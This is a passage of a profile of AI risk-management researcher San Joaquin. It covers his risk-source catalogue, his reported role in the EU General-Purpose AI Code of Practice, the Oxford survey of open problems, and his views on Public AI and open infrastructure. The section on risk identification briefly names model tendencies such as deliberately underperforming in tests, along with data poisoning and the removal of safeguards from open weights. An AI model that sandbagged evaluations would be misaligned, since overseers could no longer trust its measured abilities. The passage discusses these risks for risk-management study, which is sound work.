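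Finally, the catalogue will go out of date. Its entry on weapons, for instance, says "current systems" give little help to someone trying to build one, but that judgement is about the models of 2024. The paper acknowledges that measures may not work on more capable models. It sensibly advises providers to respond quickly to new risks and to have a procedure for stopping a deployment if a model fails fundamental risk assessments, but this doesn't keep the catalogue itself current.

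San Joaquin's résumé still listed the paper as under review in August 2025, and no revised edition or journal version is known. MIT's repository went through four versions between August 2024 and December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The catalogue's public-domain licence lets anyone update it without making anyone responsible for doing so.

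## What has his standards work fed into, and what does he argue for in public?

The best-documented uses of San Joaquin's standards work are in other research on managing AI risk. MIT's database of measures draws on the catalogue, and a large survey of the field cites it. He says he also worked on the EU's Code of Practice, though no public source shows which parts of the final text came from him or the Lab. His opinions on AI appear mainly on his website and in Hisham's profile, usually in a sentence or two.

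### The EU Code of Practice

In his résumé, San Joaquin describes his job at the Lab in one line: "Contributing to the Codes of Practice of the EU AI Act." Gil, who co-founded the Lab, calls it "a key contributor" to the final Code. Neither identifies a passage that the Lab wrote or changed, and no independent source is known to confirm Gil's description.

The size of the drafting process makes any one group's influence hard to trace. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, the non-profit Partnership on AI also lists itself among those who helped develop the text.

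The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter, the part closest to the Lab's expertise. "Contributing" could therefore mean anything from commenting on a draft to supplying wording that the chairs adopted. The chairs' and vice-chairs' statement appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

The catalogue could have played a larger role, given the dates. The chairs wrote that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier, which would be around October 2024, when the catalogue appeared. They could have used it from the start, and its public-domain licence meant they didn't have to credit it. The chapter also has providers identify systemic risks through inventories, scenario analysis and consultation with experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*,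 and a list of risk sources would be a natural starting point for an inventory.

The shared term "risk sources" is weaker evidence, because the Code and the catalogue could both have taken it from the international standards body ISO. Ziosi and colleagues quote an ISO definition that is nearly identical to the catalogue's. The Lab has some outside recognition for its expertise, since Holtman helped update the guide by Pouget and colleagues, but that guide covers JTC21's formal standards, not the Code. This evidence supports crediting the Lab with taking part and San Joaquin with working on its contribution, but not crediting either with a particular rule.

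As of late 2026 the Code is still voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect. The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a new model can show that it complies by following the Code or by other means.

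### Singapore, Paris and Berkeley

San Joaquin's résumé lists him as a featured speaker on data privacy for generative AI at The AI Summit Singapore in 2024. The event ran from 29 to 31 May, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Global AI Conference Series, The AI Summit, Announces Inaugural Launch in Singapore* (2024). He was still at CNRS@CREATE, and the subject was close to his thesis research. No recording or transcript is known.

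In February 2025 he presented a poster about the risk management catalogue at two events in Paris, AI Safety Connect and the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Both were official side events of the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. He told Hisham that many people there had found the paper useful for their policy and research work. He didn't name them, so this suggests interest but doesn't yet show that anyone used it. The IASEAI conference ended with a call for ten actions on safe and ethical AI, but nothing connects the catalogue to that call.

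Barrett and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, reportedly thank San Joaquin in version 1.1 of their risk management profile, published in January 2025. Such thanks often go to people who commented on a draft, and they don't show what he suggested. The profile covers some matters that the catalogue leaves to others. Its minimum steps for developers include setting a limit on how much risk they will tolerate and tracking important risks, such as data poisoning, even when they can't yet measure them.

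### Open problems in risk management

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the Oxford survey of February 2026, gives the fullest account of the problems the catalogue leaves unsolved. Its 29 authors include four of San Joaquin's five co-authors on the catalogue (Gipiškis, Chin, Gil and Holtman), but not San Joaquin.

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For each stage, they list open problems and the people best placed to work on them, but deliberately propose no solutions. They also classify each problem by why it is unsolved: experts may disagree, established risk management may not fit frontier AI, or organisations may fail to apply methods that experts already accept.

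In the section on identifying risk sources, they argue that AI companies consider too few sources of risk. Many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and on its tendencies, such as deliberately doing badly in tests. The frameworks give less systematic attention to the setting in which people use the model and to the tools it can reach. For example, a company might test a model as a chatbot, and a customer might then connect it to a hospital's prescription system. The model's abilities haven't changed, but a mistake can now reach a patient without a doctor reading it first, which testing the chatbot alone would not reveal.

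Older industries have methods for finding such problems, but they fit general-purpose AI badly. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take one property of a system, such as the flow through a pipe, and apply words like "no", "more" and "less" to it. Each combination suggests a way the system could depart from its design, and they then look for causes and consequences. This works best when the system has clear boundaries and a known purpose. A general-purpose model has neither, and some of its risks come from interactions, such as competition between companies, that no single component explains. Ziosi and colleagues count these interactions, and risks nobody has yet thought of, as an open problem.

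A longer list would not solve this. The survey cites earlier work that recommends taxonomies for reducing blind spots but warns that they can look more complete than they are when little data supports them. That warning also applies to the catalogue, although it is not a taxonomy. The catalogue mostly describes risk sources one at a time, and its section on deployment, the area that Ziosi and colleagues think companies neglect, consists almost entirely of measures. A provider would do better to use the entries as prompts for its own investigation than to rely on them as findings.

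Lists of measures have a different weakness, in that some of the controls lack evidence. Risk management standards require a company to consider how well each control works and how it might fail, but many controls for frontier AI are new, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. The catalogue labels immature measures "Experimental", but a company still has to assess them without that evidence.

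There is also little agreement on how much risk is acceptable, and the catalogue leaves that decision to providers and standards. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Such a threshold can show that a harm is possible, but it doesn't measure how likely or severe the harm would be.

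The survey by Ziosi and colleagues cites the catalogue as a source of controls, next to MIT's taxonomy of measures and a Google security framework, but does not include it among its four examples of AI risk collections. Together with MIT's use of the catalogue's measures, this suggests that other researchers have found those measures more useful than its risk sources. The citation is only weak evidence of wide influence, because four of the catalogue's authors helped write the survey. So did Slattery, who led the work on MIT's repository, and Newman and Madkour, who co-wrote the Berkeley profile. The field is small, and the people who write these documents often work together.

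### People, disciplines and countries

In the March 2025 profile, San Joaquin told Hisham that too few people and too little money go into making people's interaction with AI safe, but he gave no figures. The Oxford survey partly supports this claim. It identifies human–AI interaction as something companies should examine more systematically, but that recommendation does not cover budgets or staff.

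After the Paris conference, he also said there could be more international coordination, because AI affects so many people, but he didn't propose a treaty or an institution. The catalogue puts a modest version of this into practice, since standards writers in different countries can start from the same neutral text. However, it left out limits, which are much harder to agree on than vocabulary.

He believes that the humanities and social sciences have a central role in AI. He mentioned two ideas from college that he finds useful in research: concentrations of power and the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. The paradox is awkward for his own work on *In2Core*. Halving the data needed to fine-tune a model reduces the computing power each run needs, but people might then fine-tune more models, so total computing use could still rise.

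San Joaquin held similar views before he worked on standards. In *My Core Values* (San Joaquin, 2022), which he dated 5 May 2022, more than two years before he joined the Lab, he wrote that technical solutions are "necessary but insufficient" and that he could only ever be one part of a solution. He also argued that people with different backgrounds make better products together because they notice problems and uses that others miss. He gave Amazon's recruitment tool as an example of a goal that needed rethinking, because copying a company's past hiring decisions seems neutral until someone discovers that they were biased against women.

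These arguments are based on experience, and the page cites no research. Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that involving affected people leads to fairer definitions of a problem, but they add that organisations have few systematic ways of involving them.

Elsewhere on his website, San Joaquin writes that he wants as many people as possible to benefit from AI, without further harm to marginalised groups. His definition of trustworthy AI includes being "harmless when misused", which is a very demanding standard. He says he uses Medium to explain his work to people from other backgrounds, but he has no known essays there on AI policy. He also has no known public statements on extinction risk or on how soon much more powerful AI might arrive.

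### Open infrastructure and Public AI

San Joaquin told Hisham he was pleased to see some progress on "genuine open-source infrastructure" for safe AI, and on giving more people access to the resources needed to develop AI. He didn't say whether this should include publishing the weights of the most capable models. Shared datasets, testing tools and computing power could also count as infrastructure.

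The main disagreement is over open weights. Supporters argue that they let outsiders study and adapt models without depending on a few companies. Opponents reply that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that the developer can't recall the model, a danger the catalogue lists as a risk source.

Part of the dispute is about "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. Ziosi and colleagues treat the marginal risk of open models as unsettled. They also warn that developers choose different baselines. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, every release can look acceptable while total risk keeps growing.

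San Joaquin writes in his résumé that he co-authored "a foundational document" of a global network that wants AI research to serve the public interest and AI to become public infrastructure. The résumé links to the Public AI Network, a coalition that grew out of conversations between Joshua Tan, Nick Garcia and SJ Klein in the summer of 2023, according to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025).

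The résumé doesn't name the document. The network's best-known text, the white paper *Public AI* (Public AI Network, 2024), credits eight other people and doesn't include San Joaquin among the many people it thanks. *An Alternative to Regulation*, a workshop paper by Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), has no link to him either. The most likely candidate is a wiki document that the network's website describes as "where it all began". Anyone can edit it, so co-authorship could mean drafting large parts of it or adding a few lines, and there is no known list of its contributors.

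The white paper sets out the network's full case, though San Joaquin may not agree with all of it. It compares AI to railways, libraries and the BBC, and proposes that governments fund computing power, datasets and complete AI services that anyone can use free or at cost. It argues that regulation can slow companies down but can't give the public control over the technology's direction. One of its examples is AI Singapore, the national programme with which San Joaquin built his pneumonia classifier in 2020.

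The white paper concedes that a public AI service might need as much initial investment as a traditional utility, although it expects existing public and open-source components to reduce the cost. Wider access would also help people who want to misuse AI, unless the public provider kept restrictions like those private companies use. The network responds that the public should have ultimate control over such systems, but this depends on finding workable ways for large numbers of people to exercise that control.
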